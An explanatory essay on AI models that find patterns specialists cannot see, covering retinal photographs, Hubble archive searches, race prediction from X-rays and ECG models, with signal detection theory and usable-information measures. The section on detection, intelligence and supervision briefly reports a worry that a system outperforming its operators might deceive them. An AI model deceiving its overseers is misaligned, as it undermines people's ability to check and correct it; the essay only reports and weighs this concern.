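# AI systems that find patterns people cannot see, and whether that makes them superintelligent

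## What does it mean to say that AI finds patterns beyond human perception?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems find patterns that people had missed, sometimes in data that specialists had studied for generations. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained a model that predicts a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, used software to search the Hubble Space Telescope's archive for rare objects in two and a half days. Both systems did something that people had not done, but the obstacle for people differed in each case.

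Ophthalmologists have examined living retinas since the mid-1800s, but they knew of no sign that distinguished a man's from a woman's. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a second model that predicts sex from retinal photographs, and reports that retina specialists "cannot readily perform this task". The kind of pattern these models use is *hidden from perception*, meaning that an expert cannot detect it even when looking directly at the item that contains it.

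Two merging galaxies are easy to recognise in an image because gravity has pulled their discs out of shape. According to ESA/Hubble's *Researchers discover hundreds of cosmic anomalies with help from AI* (2026), the press release on the search, trained scientists excel at spotting such objects but have too much data to go through. These patterns are *hidden by volume*, meaning that a person could recognise them, but they lie in more data than people can in practice examine. At ten seconds each, the 99.6 million images would take one person about 138 working years of 2,000 hours. A hundred people would need well over a year, which is expensive but conceivable. Euclid, a European space telescope that began its survey in 2023, will cover billions of galaxies, and each billion would take the same hundred people about fourteen years.

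### Learning from labelled examples

A pattern is a statistical regularity in data that helps to predict or explain something of interest. For example, dark clouds make rain more likely but not certain. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation between sex and the angle between certain blood vessels in the retina, so the angle is evidence of a person's sex but not proof. A pattern need not have a known cause, and it may not hold in other data.

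Poplin and colleagues explain how a model comes to contain such a regularity. Their neural network uses a long sequence of arithmetic operations to turn the pixel values of a photograph into a prediction. The prediction depends on 22 million adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values, so the first predictions are worthless. During training, the program compares its prediction for a photograph with the known answer, called the label, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times with photographs from 284,335 patients. The programmers supply the photographs and answers, but no one specifies which part of the retina matters. A network of this size could also memorise its training photographs, so the researchers stopped training once performance on a held-back set no longer improved, then tested the network on 13,025 other patients.

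Labels are often scarce. The Hubble software, AnomalyMatch, began with three labelled anomalies, all discs of dust and gas around young stars. O'Ryan and Gómez trained it, labelled the images it ranked highest and trained it again, repeating this until they had 375 anomalies and 1,025 ordinary images. The software also trained on about 99,000 unlabelled images, using its most confident predictions as provisional labels.

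*Ground truth* is the independently established correct answer against which a prediction is scored. For the retinal photographs, it has to come from another source, since nobody could tell a person's sex from the image. The UK Biobank, a large British health study that supplied many of the photographs, recorded each participant's sex. Such records can contain errors. In the test set of Korot and colleagues, one photograph came from a person whose genetic sex differed from the recorded one, and the model's prediction was counted as a mistake although it matched the genetic sex. The Hubble images had no such record, so O'Ryan classified the candidates himself, using their shape and the astronomical literature. The ground truth there is largely one expert's judgement. The new gravitational lenses on his list (galaxies whose gravity bends the light of something behind them) remain candidates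 until someone models them or observes them further.

### Reading an AUC

Models that sort cases into two classes usually return a score for each case, and the common summary of how well the scores work is the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name is forbidding but the number has a simple reading. Pick one positive and one negative case at random. The AUC is the chance that the model gives the positive case the higher score, with ties counting as half:

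AUC = P(positive scores higher) + ½ P(scores are equal)

Suppose three positive cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negative cases score 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a positive case with a negative one. The positive case scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Poplin and colleagues report an AUC of 0.97 for sex, so their model correctly ranks about 97 of every 100 random pairs of one man and one woman.

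An AUC differs from the percentage of correct answers, which depends on the cut-off chosen to turn scores into answers. The AUC also doesn't reflect how rare the positive cases are. Suppose a test catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary objects. If one object in a thousand is an anomaly, then out of a million objects the test flags 900 of the 1,000 anomalies and 99,900 ordinary objects, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. O'Ryan and Gómez, whose anomalies are very rare, inspected the 5,000 highest-ranked images rather than setting a cut-off or treating their scores as probabilities.

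The figure also depends on both the model and the data. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported only 0.80 on the same task with photographs from a mixed clinical population.

### Narrow, general and superhuman

Both the retina model and AnomalyMatch are narrow systems. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines a *narrow* system as one for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a *general* system as one that handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a general system at about human level.) The paper rates performance on a separate scale. It classes AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence,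 as narrow but better at this task than the world's top scientists.

The two-way division is crude. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to it and propose five grades of generality instead in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). The two systems here lend some support to their objection. The network that predicts sex from the retina also predicts whether the patient smokes, and AnomalyMatch picked out a type of quasar image that it had no examples of. Still, each system works with only one kind of image.

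*Superhuman* means little until someone specifies which people a system is being compared with. Morris and colleagues reserve the word for systems that outperform 100% of humans. The newsletter One Useful Thing also allows a much weaker sense, better than most humans. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* says that people differ so widely at any given cognitive task that there is no single "human level" to exceed.

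The gap between an AI system and human perception depends on which people are tested, as a study of retinal photographs shows. Dieck and colleagues trained a network that classified 82.9% of photographs correctly, and set up an online quiz that 210 people completed. After a tutorial and 50 practice images with feedback, the participants averaged 54% on 50 test images, where guessing would give about half. Their pooled answers reached 58%, and the top performers scored around 70%. The network leads the typical participant by 29 points and the best by about 13. The comparison is loose because Dieck and colleagues do not state whether the network and the participants were tested on the same images.

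Specialists are not necessarily the "best experts" for this comparison. Ophthalmologists did no better in the quiz than anyone else. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues likewise found that 26 ophthalmologists scored at chance level, but their scores rose markedly after they were trained in what to look for. Ophthalmologists don't practise this task in their work because no clinic needs it done. Comparing an AI system with specialists who haven't been trained in the task therefore overstates its advantage, and "hidden from perception" describes what experts cannot detect at a given time, with the training they have had.

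The gap between people and the network shrinks or disappears if the people are a team with computers and instruments. Dieck and colleagues cite a study by Yamashita and colleagues, who measured features that people had chosen, such as vessel angles and colour, and combined them statistically. Their method reached an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.97 for the network of Poplin and colleagues, though Yamashita and colleagues used a far smaller and younger sample. If the team may use more than the photograph, a genetic test will do better than any retinal model, and if it may run the network itself, the comparison between team and network no longer makes sense.

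In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) regard this as a general difficulty, because what people can do changes as their technology improves. They therefore fix the human side of the comparison at the technology of 2010. Morris and colleagues do not settle whether the people should have tools, and suggest that it may depend on the task. For the safety of a self-driving car, they prefer a comparison with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. This seems the better approach for systems already in use, where the practical question is what people would otherwise do.

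The same test gives a mixed result for the Hubble archive. On a single image, the expert is the judge. O'Ryan and Gómez removed duplicates from the 5,000 top-ranked images, leaving 1,339, and O'Ryan classed 163 of those as ordinary galaxies. No unaided person can compete across the whole archive, but people using software did the search.

The human side of the comparison is often missing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) criticizes existing tests of general AI for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. The retina work had the same gap at first. Poplin and colleagues compared their score of 0.97 with 0.50, the value for guessing, and other groups later provided the human scores.

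### Useful speed

A system is fast enough to be useful if its result arrives in time for someone to act on it, so the deadline depends on the use. Distant galaxies will look the same in ten years, so finishing a search in two and a half days matters mainly because researchers can correct it and run it again. In a clinic, the deadline may be the end of the appointment. Standard heart-risk calculators need a cholesterol value from a blood sample, and Poplin and colleagues note that in one American registry fewer than 30% of patients had all the data required. A retinal photograph, by contrast, is quick and cheap to take.

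Human review also takes time. AnomalyMatch processed about 460 images a second, but its ranking was of little use to astronomy until O'Ryan had checked more than a thousand candidates by eye. Some answers aren't urgent because nobody would act on them. For example, Korot and colleagues say that predicting sex from the retina, as their model does, has no inherent clinical utility.

### Detection, intelligence and supervision

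Accounts of such results tend to combine three claims that each need their own evidence: that a system detects more than people do, that it is more intelligent than people, and that people can no longer supervise it.

A device can detect things people cannot without being intelligent, as a Geiger counter does with radiation. A superintelligence, in the standard sense, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a lead in one domain falls far short of that. Superintelligence also does not guarantee that a system can find a given pattern. If a photograph holds no trace of a disease, even a superintelligent system will not find the disease in it.

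Human oversight means the arrangements by which people check, correct or stop an AI system. These people need not detect the pattern themselves. A clerk could score the retina model against the register of participants without looking at an eye. But the clerk needs ground truth, which may come late. Poplin and colleagues also trained a model to predict major cardiac events within five years of the photograph, and a prediction that a patient will have none takes the full five years to confirm.

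Greater intelligence does not by itself end human supervision. Morris and colleagues argue that more capable systems make higher degrees of autonomy possible, but designers and users still decide how much to grant. In *What is AI superintelligence?*, Salim (2024) asserts but does not demonstrate that people can keep a high level of control over a highly automated system. Morris and colleagues also worry that a system that outperforms its operators across a broad range of tasks might deceive them. Greater intelligence may well make supervision harder, but a high AUC on retinal photographs is not evidence that this has happened.

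Supervision can also be inadequate when a system is no more intelligent or perceptive than its users. An astronomer can check any one of AnomalyMatch's results in seconds. But nobody has gone through the more than 99 million images it ranked below the top 5,000, so nobody knows how many anomalies it missed.

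## How can a machine detect a pattern that an expert misses in the same data?

If a neural network outperforms an ophthalmologist on the same photograph, it must be making better use of what the photograph contains. One way is to add up many differences that are each too faint for anyone to notice. Signal detection theory, the mathematics psychologists use to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, can be used to calculate how much this adding can help and when it fails.

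### Measuring the distance between two groups

Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, begins with a person on a foggy night who thinks that someone may be approaching. A dim outline, the sound of footsteps and a trace of perfume combine into a single number, the strength of the evidence. The number tends to be higher when someone is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next, so a high value is sometimes a false alarm. How well the number separates the two situations depends on the distance between their averages, measured in units of this variation. The symbol for that distance is d' (read "d-prime"):

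d' = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely values scatter around their average. Statisticians call this scatter noise, even when it is only ordinary variation between people. Suppose a certain blood vessel in the retina averages 101 micrometres wide in men and 100 in women, with a standard deviation of 20 in each sex. Then d' is 1/20, or 0.05, and the two groups overlap almost completely.

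If both groups follow the bell-shaped normal curve with the same scatter, d' converts directly into an AUC. Pick one case from each group and subtract one value from the other. In units of the standard deviation, the difference is d' on average. Its own standard deviation is √2, because both values vary. The positive case scores higher whenever the difference is above zero, so

AUC = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. A d' of 0.05 gives an AUC of about 0.51. Someone who used this vessel to tell a man's photograph from a woman's would be right in about 51 pairs out of 100, and nobody would notice such a small advantage over guessing.

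### Adding up weak cues

A cue is any measurement that carries some evidence about the answer. Jones (2016), in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, sets out the best way to combine cues whose noise is independent, meaning that a chance high value in one makes a high value in another no more likely. Each cue receives a weight proportional to its own d', and the observer adds the weighted values. If every cue has a standard deviation of 1, a cue with this weight adds d'² to the distance between the groups and also d'² to the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Dividing the total distance by the total standard deviation gives

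d' (combined) = √(d'₁² + d'₂² + … + d'ₙ²)

Two cues with d' of 0.3 and 0.4 therefore combine to give 0.5.

If 1,600 independent cues are each as weak as the vessel width, a person could inspect any one of them and find nothing, but their combined d' is √(1,600 × 0.05²), or 2, which gives an AUC of about 0.92. Adding the cues with equal weights increases the distance between the groups to 1,600 × 0.05, or 80. The standard deviation grows only to √1,600, or 40, because chance high values in some cues offset chance low values in others.

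The basic operation of a neural network is also a weighted sum, and training adjusts the weights, along with other parameters. This doesn't determine whether a particular network relies on many faint cues or a few strong ones. Researchers investigated that question for one network by degrading X-ray images and testing the network again.

### Noise that the cues share

The calculation changes drastically if the noise is not independent. Hays (1995), in *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, uses a formula by Sorkin and Dai for groups of people who pool their judgements, and the same formula applies to cues. For n cues that each have a d' of d, where the noise in every pair has a correlation of ρ,

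d'² (combined) = n·d² / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose that 1% of the variance in each cue (ρ = 0.01) comes from a source common to all of them, such as a camera flash that is brighter on some days than on others. The combined d' of the 1,600 cues falls from 2 to about 0.49, and the AUC from 0.92 to about 0.63. The distance between the groups is still 80, but the shared noise pushes all the cues in the same direction and does not cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum rises from 40 to about 165. Adding more cues hardly helps, because d' cannot exceed d/√ρ, which is 0.5 here, however many cues there are.

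This ceiling assumes that every cue is equally strong. The full formula in Hays has a further term, which grows as the strengths of the cues become more unequal. Suppose that half of the 1,600 cues have a d' of 0.1 and the other half carry no evidence. The average is still 0.05 and the correlation is still 0.01, but the best possible d' is now about 2.07, compared with 0.49 when the cues were equal. The shared noise still does some harm, since the same unequal cues would give about 2.83 if their noise were independent. The cues that carry no evidence help because they contain the shared noise. For example, an overexposed photograph is too bright everywhere, so an observer can measure the excess brightness in places where men and women do not differ and subtract it elsewhere.

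Summing many weak cues works when their noise is independent or differs in form from the pattern, but not when they share noise that mimics it. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* makes this point about the brain, where noise that looks exactly like the signal does not average away, however many neurons contribute.

Neuroscientists disagree about how far this limits real neurons. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* reports that correlated noise limits the information that neurons carry about the direction of a moving pattern. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) finds that the largest shared noise overlaps with the signal, but not closely enough to impose a ceiling on the information. It uses recordings of roughly 17,600 to 21,500 neurons in each of five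 mice as they viewed stripes tilted by 43 to 47 degrees. The noise still reduces the benefit of adding neurons. In one mouse, the paper's fitted trend implies that doubling the number of neurons adds about 43% to the information, whereas independent neurons would add 100%. The claim that there is no ceiling extrapolates this trend far beyond the number of neurons that anyone has recorded.

### The ideal observer and human efficiency

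Vision scientists measure people against an *ideal observer*, a theoretical observer that performs a task as well as the available data allow. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* explains that, to detect a known pattern in normally distributed noise, the ideal observer computes a weighted sum of pixel intensities and compares it with a threshold. The weights depend on the pattern and on how the noise in different pixels is correlated, so it subtracts shared noise where possible.

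*Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* gives the usual definition of a person's efficiency:

efficiency = (d' human / d' ideal)²

Efficiency compares squared values of d' because d'² grows in proportion to the number of equal, independent cues. A person with an efficiency of 25% does as well as an ideal observer who has only a quarter of the cues. In this sense, efficiency measures the share of the relevant information that the person uses, as *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* describes it.

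People's efficiency in perceptual decisions can be quite high, reaching about 50% in earlier work cited in *Evidence for a Global Sampling Process in Extraction of Summary Statistics*, but it drops as the signal gets weaker. According to *Seeing and Hearing a Word*, halving a signal's energy would reduce the ideal observer's d' to about 71% of its previous value and a human viewer's to about 38%. By the paper's calculation, human efficiency at detecting a signal cannot exceed roughly 30% when the person's d' is 1. A cue with a d' of 0.05 is far weaker, in the range where human efficiency is lowest.

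The retina quiz by Dieck and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much information people use from a pattern they can't perceive. For an observer who doesn't favour either answer, the sensitivity d' is 2Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the proportion of correct answers and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The average participant's 54% corresponds to a d' of 0.20, and the network's 82.9% to 1.90. The information used is proportional to the square of d', so if the two sets of images were equally hard, the average participant used about 1% of the information that the network used, and an even smaller share of what an ideal observer would use.

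The same calculation gives about 30% for the top performers, who scored around 70%, but luck could explain their scores. If all 210 participants had a true ability of 54%, about three of them would still get 70% or more on a 50-image test.

### Information that is present but unusable

Researchers can calculate an ideal observer for artificial images because they know the statistics of the pattern and the noise, but nobody knows these statistics for retinal images. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers a measure that doesn't require them, because it concerns the information a particular kind of observer can extract.

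Their starting point is a problem with Claude Shannon's information theory, which takes no account of how hard information is to use. An intercepted message in code contains a great deal of information about the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense, since someone with unlimited computing power could decipher it. To anyone else it is almost worthless. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set of prediction rules, V, that an observer is able to use. Each rule takes an input x, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The penalty for a prediction is −log₂ of the probability that the rule gave to the correct answer, so a confident mistake costs a lot. Two quantities follow:

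- H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty that any rule in V achieves without seeing the input.
- H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty that any rule in V achieves with the input.

The *predictive V-information* is the reduction in penalty that the input makes possible:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible rule, this is the same as Shannon's measure.

When half the answers to a yes/no question are yes, the best prediction without the photograph is 50%, and the penalty is −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit. An observer who can do no better than chance with the photograph still predicts 50% each time and gets the same 1-bit penalty, so the observer extracts 0 bits of information. A model that is always 90% confident and well calibrated is right 90% of the time. Its penalty is 0.152 bits when it is right and 3.322 bits when it is wrong. The average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about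 0.47 bits, so the model extracts about 0.53 bits from the photograph. V-information depends on the best rule in the set, so any set that contains this model has at least 0.53 bits available.

On this measure, an observer who is 90% confident but right only half the time does worse than someone who never looks at the photograph, with an average penalty of 1.74 bits. Xu and colleagues prevent negative averages by requiring that V always include the option of ignoring the input, but individual cases can still be negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single cases, on which the calibrated model gains 0.85 bits from each photograph it gets right and loses 2.32 bits on each one it gets wrong.

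In Shannon's theory, processing data cannot increase the information they contain about something else, but it can increase V-information, the information that an observer with limited computing power can use. Deciphering a message adds no Shannon information, but it lets an ordinary reader understand the contents. Xu and colleagues view neural network training similarly, since the network converts pixels into features from which a simple rule can predict the answer.

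Some patterns can't be detected by adding up cues. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that data may hold a lot of information about an answer in a form so nonlinear that a given model can use little of it. Suppose two blood vessels are each wide in half of men and half of women, and narrow in the rest, but their widths always match in women and always differ in men. Neither width alone is evidence of a person's sex, and any weighted sum of the two has the same average in both sexes, so its d' is 0. But a rule that checks whether the widths match is always right and extracts the full 1 bit of information about sex. A network with several layers can learn this rule, while a person who examines features one at a time will find nothing.

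### Why people miss the cues

A person may score at chance either because no rule they can apply would work or because they have not learned one that would. The score is the same in both cases, but the V-information for that person is zero only in the first.

The human visual system can make patterns harder to detect. Landy notes that neurons vary in their response to the same stimulus, so a viewer adds noise to every cue. A computer program reads the same stored pixel values every time.

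People are also limited in how many cues they can combine efficiently. Jones reviews experiments in which people judged a repeated stimulus. With up to five observations, their sensitivity grew with the square root of the number of observations, as expected for independent cues, but with seven it fell short. In another experiment, people who estimated the average size of several objects did better with two or four objects, but did not gain significantly from having eight. Jones leaves open whether people run out of attention or memory or switch to a cruder strategy. Even a person who combined eight of the weak cues perfectly would reach a d' of only 0.14 and an AUC of 0.54. Sharing the work among several people also has limits. Hays found that pairs pooled their readings of a display efficiently, but that efficiency declined as the groups grew.

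Memory for past cases matters because someone has to discover a cue before using it. In the vessel example, a clinician would need to see about 3,200 men and 3,200 women before the difference between the sexes stood out from chance, by the common standard of two standard errors. The clinician would also have to remember all 6,400 vessel widths, along with each patient's sex, and average them accurately. Poplin and colleagues trained their model on data from 284,335 patients. If half of them were men, a difference of this size would be about 13 times its standard error.

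Computers also need many cases. With only 100 labelled photographs of each sex, a computer would estimate the weights for the 1,600 independent cues so inaccurately that the combined d' would be about 0.67 instead of 2. A computer that considers a wider range of rules needs more data, because more of those rules will fit the sample by chance.

The remaining reason is that most experts have never had labelled feedback on the question. Jones considers whether people learn how much weight to give a cue from feedback, in which case they should start at chance on a completely new task, or by sensing directly how reliable the cue is. The evidence he reviews somewhat favours the latter. But sensing that a cue is reliable helps only someone who already knows what it means. An ophthalmologist may judge the angle between two vessels precisely and still not know whether a wide angle suggests a man or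 a woman. If someone guessed the direction of each of the 1,600 cues and got half of them wrong, the sum would have a d' of 0, which is no better than chance.

An expert who has never had feedback on a pattern may lack the training to see it rather than the ability. This may explain much of the gap between ophthalmologists and networks in predicting sex, since the ophthalmologists tested by Delavari and colleagues scored markedly higher after training. Participants in the quiz by Dieck and colleagues did get feedback on 50 practice images, but that was too few to rule this explanation out. With 25 images of each sex, a cue would have to differ between the sexes by nearly 0.6 standard deviations (its d') to stand out by two standard errors, so even someone with perfect eyesight and memory could have learned only the strongest cues.

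## Which signals has AI found in medical data that specialists do not see?

Many of the best-documented patterns that people cannot see come from medicine, because hospitals store scans and recordings along with what later happened to the patient. Researchers can take a scan that a specialist read as normal, look up the later diagnosis and use it as the training label. Some of the resulting models predict things that specialists are not known to read from the data, such as a person's sex from a retinal photograph. Others detect diseases that specialists also find in the same data, but less often than the models do. Researchers can tell which kind of model they have only by testing specialists on the same cases, and several of the best-known studies did not include such a test.

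### Heart risk in retinal photographs

In an early example from 2017, Poplin and colleagues tried to predict sex and several other traits from the photographs. Their predictions of age were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age every time. Their predictions accounted for about 36% of the variation in systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, but only 13% of the variation in body-mass index.

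The network was much less impressive at predicting heart attacks and similar events, the prediction of most medical interest. Among 11,835 people with no earlier cardiac event, 105 had one within five years, and the network predicted these events with an AUC of 0.70. Because there were so few events, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.65 to 0.74. SCORE, a European risk calculator, reached 0.72, and adding the network's prediction did not improve that figure. SCORE was apparently calculated without cholesterol, one of its usual inputs, because UK Biobank had no cholesterol values available at the time.

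Age alone predicts the same events with an AUC of 0.66. A network can estimate age from the retina, so much of its apparent ability to predict heart risk may come from estimating age. *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* (Gerrits, Elen and colleagues, 2020) examined this possibility with images from 3,000 people in Qatar and found that age and sex do influence the predictions.

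The test patients came from the same two sources as the training photographs. This is a weaker test than *external validation*, which means testing a model on data from places, machines or periods not used to build it. The later quiz by Dieck and colleagues asked people to judge only sex, so it doesn't show how well they can judge age or heart risk.

### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-described race (Asian, Black or White) from X-rays. They treat race as a social category, not a biological one. Radiologists widely believe the task is almost impossible, but the study reports no test of radiologists, so this is an assumption.

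The external validation is much stronger than in the retinal work. The researchers had three collections of chest X-rays, from 53,073, 65,400 and 90,518 patients. When they trained a network on one collection and tested it on another, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the racial group and the pair of collections. Networks trained on chest CT scans, which image the body in slices, reached AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90 on outside collections. A network for mammograms reached 0.81 on patients from the same source as its training data.

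Gichoya and colleagues then tried to explain the result. If the networks were detecting body size, body size alone should predict race well, but body-mass index gave an AUC of only 0.55. Breast density gave 0.54, the diagnoses recorded for each patient gave at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body size reached 0.65. Bone density also differs on average between Black and White patients, so the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the images, where bone shows up, and the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95. Disease may still be part of the explanation, because the AUC was 0.75 when they trained a network on data in which the groups had the same distribution of diseases.

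They also filtered the images heavily. A low-pass filter removes fine detail and keeps broad areas of light and dark, and networks trained on such images did well until the pictures were badly degraded. A high-pass filter keeps only edges and texture, and networks still did well on high-pass images that the radiologists on the team could not recognize as X-rays. Noise and blur reduced performance more, with noise lowering the AUC to 0.74–0.80 and blur to 0.64–0.72. Predictions were slightly better than chance even with images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels.

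The signal was also spread across the image. The researchers divided the image into nine squares, and in most cases a network given only one square did almost as well as a network given the whole image. An AUC of 0.97 corresponds to a d' of about 2.7. If the nine squares carried equal and independent evidence, each would have a d' one third as large, and a network with one square would reach an AUC of only about 0.73. The squares must therefore largely repeat the same evidence. Something that affects the whole image would fit, such as the texture of tissue or the way a machine processes images. But performance held up on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital, which is evidence against the machine as the source.

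Other groups have predicted race less accurately. Jabbour and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.66 on chest X-rays from 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues, who cite this result, suggest that a different training method might explain the gap. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, even at other institutions. Their predictions of race were weaker, did not transfer well and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. AI's ability to predict race is well established for X-rays, but nobody has explained it, and it does not extend to every kind of medical image.

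### Why the race result matters for supervision

A radiologist checks a diagnostic model's output by looking at the X-ray and judging whether the diagnosis fits. The radiologist can see and correct an ordinary mistake, such as a rib labelled as a tumour, but cannot tell whether the model has also used a trace of the patient's race, because radiologists cannot perceive that trace.

Gichoya and colleagues did not test whether diagnostic models use race in this way. Their concern comes from earlier work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who found that chest X-ray models wrongly classed Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male patients. A model's ability to recognise race could cause such a difference, but so could other factors.

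One proposed remedy is to remove the features that reveal race, so that a model cannot use them. The filtering experiments suggest that this may be impossible for X-rays, because evidence of race remains in small patches, coarse shading and fine texture. Gichoya and colleagues instead recommend auditing a model's performance by race, sex and age, which can be done without anyone being able to see those features.

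Suppose a model misses 10% of the diseased patients in one group and 20% in another. A reviewer who goes through the cases one at a time finds missed diagnoses in both groups and has no reason to suspect a pattern. An audit that compares 500 diseased patients from each group finds 50 misses in the first and 100 in the second, a difference of about 4.5 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. With only 50 diseased patients from each group, the audit finds 5 misses and 10, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors, which could be chance.

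The audit also requires data on which group each patient belongs to. Race was unknown for 28% of the patients in one of the three chest X-ray collections and 15% in another. Gichoya and colleagues left out Native American patients because there were too few to analyse. Even a large audit shows that error rates differ without explaining why.

### Disease in heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, usually for ten seconds. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers that raises the risk of stroke. It often comes and goes, so an ECG of someone who has it may show a normal rhythm.

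In 2019, Attia and colleagues trained a network to identify patients with atrial fibrillation from electrocardiograms that looked normal. *How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine* reports that their data came from more than 180,000 patients. According to *A Systematic Review on the Effectiveness of Machine Learning*, the AUC was 0.87 in a test set where 8.4% of patients had verified atrial fibrillation. The network flagged 79.0% of those patients and correctly cleared 79.5% of the others. Because most patients did not have the condition, only about one in four flagged patients had it. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular diseases* reports that the AUC rose to 0.90 when the network could use several electrocardiograms from each patient.

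The network must be using something other than an irregular rhythm, because the tracings don't contain one. *Artificial Intelligence–driven Detection, Mapping, and Personalized Therapy for Atrial Fibrillation* describes the usual explanation, that early disease of the heart's upper chambers leaves faint signs in the tracing even while the rhythm is normal. This is more a premise of the work than a finding. Selecting normal-looking tracings also doesn't measure how well cardiologists would do if asked to guess which patients had atrial fibrillation.

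Attia and colleagues drew their training and test patients from the same collection. Suzuki, Motogi and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying patients with atrial fibrillation during sinus rhythm on ECG*, confirmed in Japan that a network can do the task, but found that it did especially well when the data included tracings taken after a patient's first recorded episode. By then the arrhythmia or its treatment may have changed the heart, whereas screening is meant to find people before a first recorded episode. Tarabanis, Koesmahargyo and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Sinus Electrocardiograms for the Detection of Paroxysmal Atrial Fibrillation*, say it is unclear how much the method adds to established clinical scores.

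EchoNext, a newer system, uses ECGs to look for structural heart disease. According to *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, this includes weak pumping, thickened heart muscle, faulty valves, high pressure in the arteries of the lungs and fluid around the heart. Doctors normally diagnose these conditions with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. The developers used echocardiograms to label the ECGs, with more than a million pairs from over 230,000 patients. EchoNext's AUC at their own hospitals was 0.85.

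In this case the developers did measure human performance. Physics World reports that 13 cardiologists took part. NewYork-Presbyterian, the hospital group where EchoNext originated, reports 3,200 ECG readings, half of them done with the system's help. EchoNext scored 77%, and the cardiologists scored 64% on their own and 69% with its help. The hospital group presents these figures as the share of disease identified, while Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors* describes the cardiologists' figure as accuracy, which would also count false alarms. If it is accuracy, and about half of the tracings came from people with the disease, 64% is better than guessing. That would mean cardiologists can detect structural heart disease from an ECG to some extent, though less reliably than EchoNext. They have little practice at it because they normally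 order an ultrasound scan.

An independent group has since tested EchoNext-Mini, a smaller public version of EchoNext, on 45,878 patients from a Boston hospital without retraining it. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.820 on the developers' own test set. The AUC ranged across conditions from 0.68 for thickened heart muscle to 0.84 for poor function of the right side of the heart.

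The model's probabilities for individual conditions were much too high. On average it gave patients a 40% chance of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, when only 5% had it. The AUC does not measure this error because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Otabor and colleagues found the same problem in the developers' own test set, so the move to a new hospital did not cause it. A simple adjustment based on how common each condition was in the training data largely corrected it. All the patients in their study later had an echocardiogram, and 47% had structural heart disease, so the test does not show how well the model would perform in the general population.

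Some ECG models have done well in several countries. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* describes one that detects hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Its AUC was 0.96 in the original study and 0.92 in patients from Bern, Oxford and Seoul.

### Later disease from one night of sleep

Sleep clinics record brain activity, heartbeat, muscle activity and breathing through the night. According to *A foundation model for sleep-based risk stratification and clinical outcomes*, doctors often reduce all this to a single index of how often breathing stops or becomes shallow. Specialists may be unable to perceive some of the remaining information, but the amount of data also makes it hard to review. An eight-hour recording contains 960 of the 30-second segments they normally score, with several signals in each.

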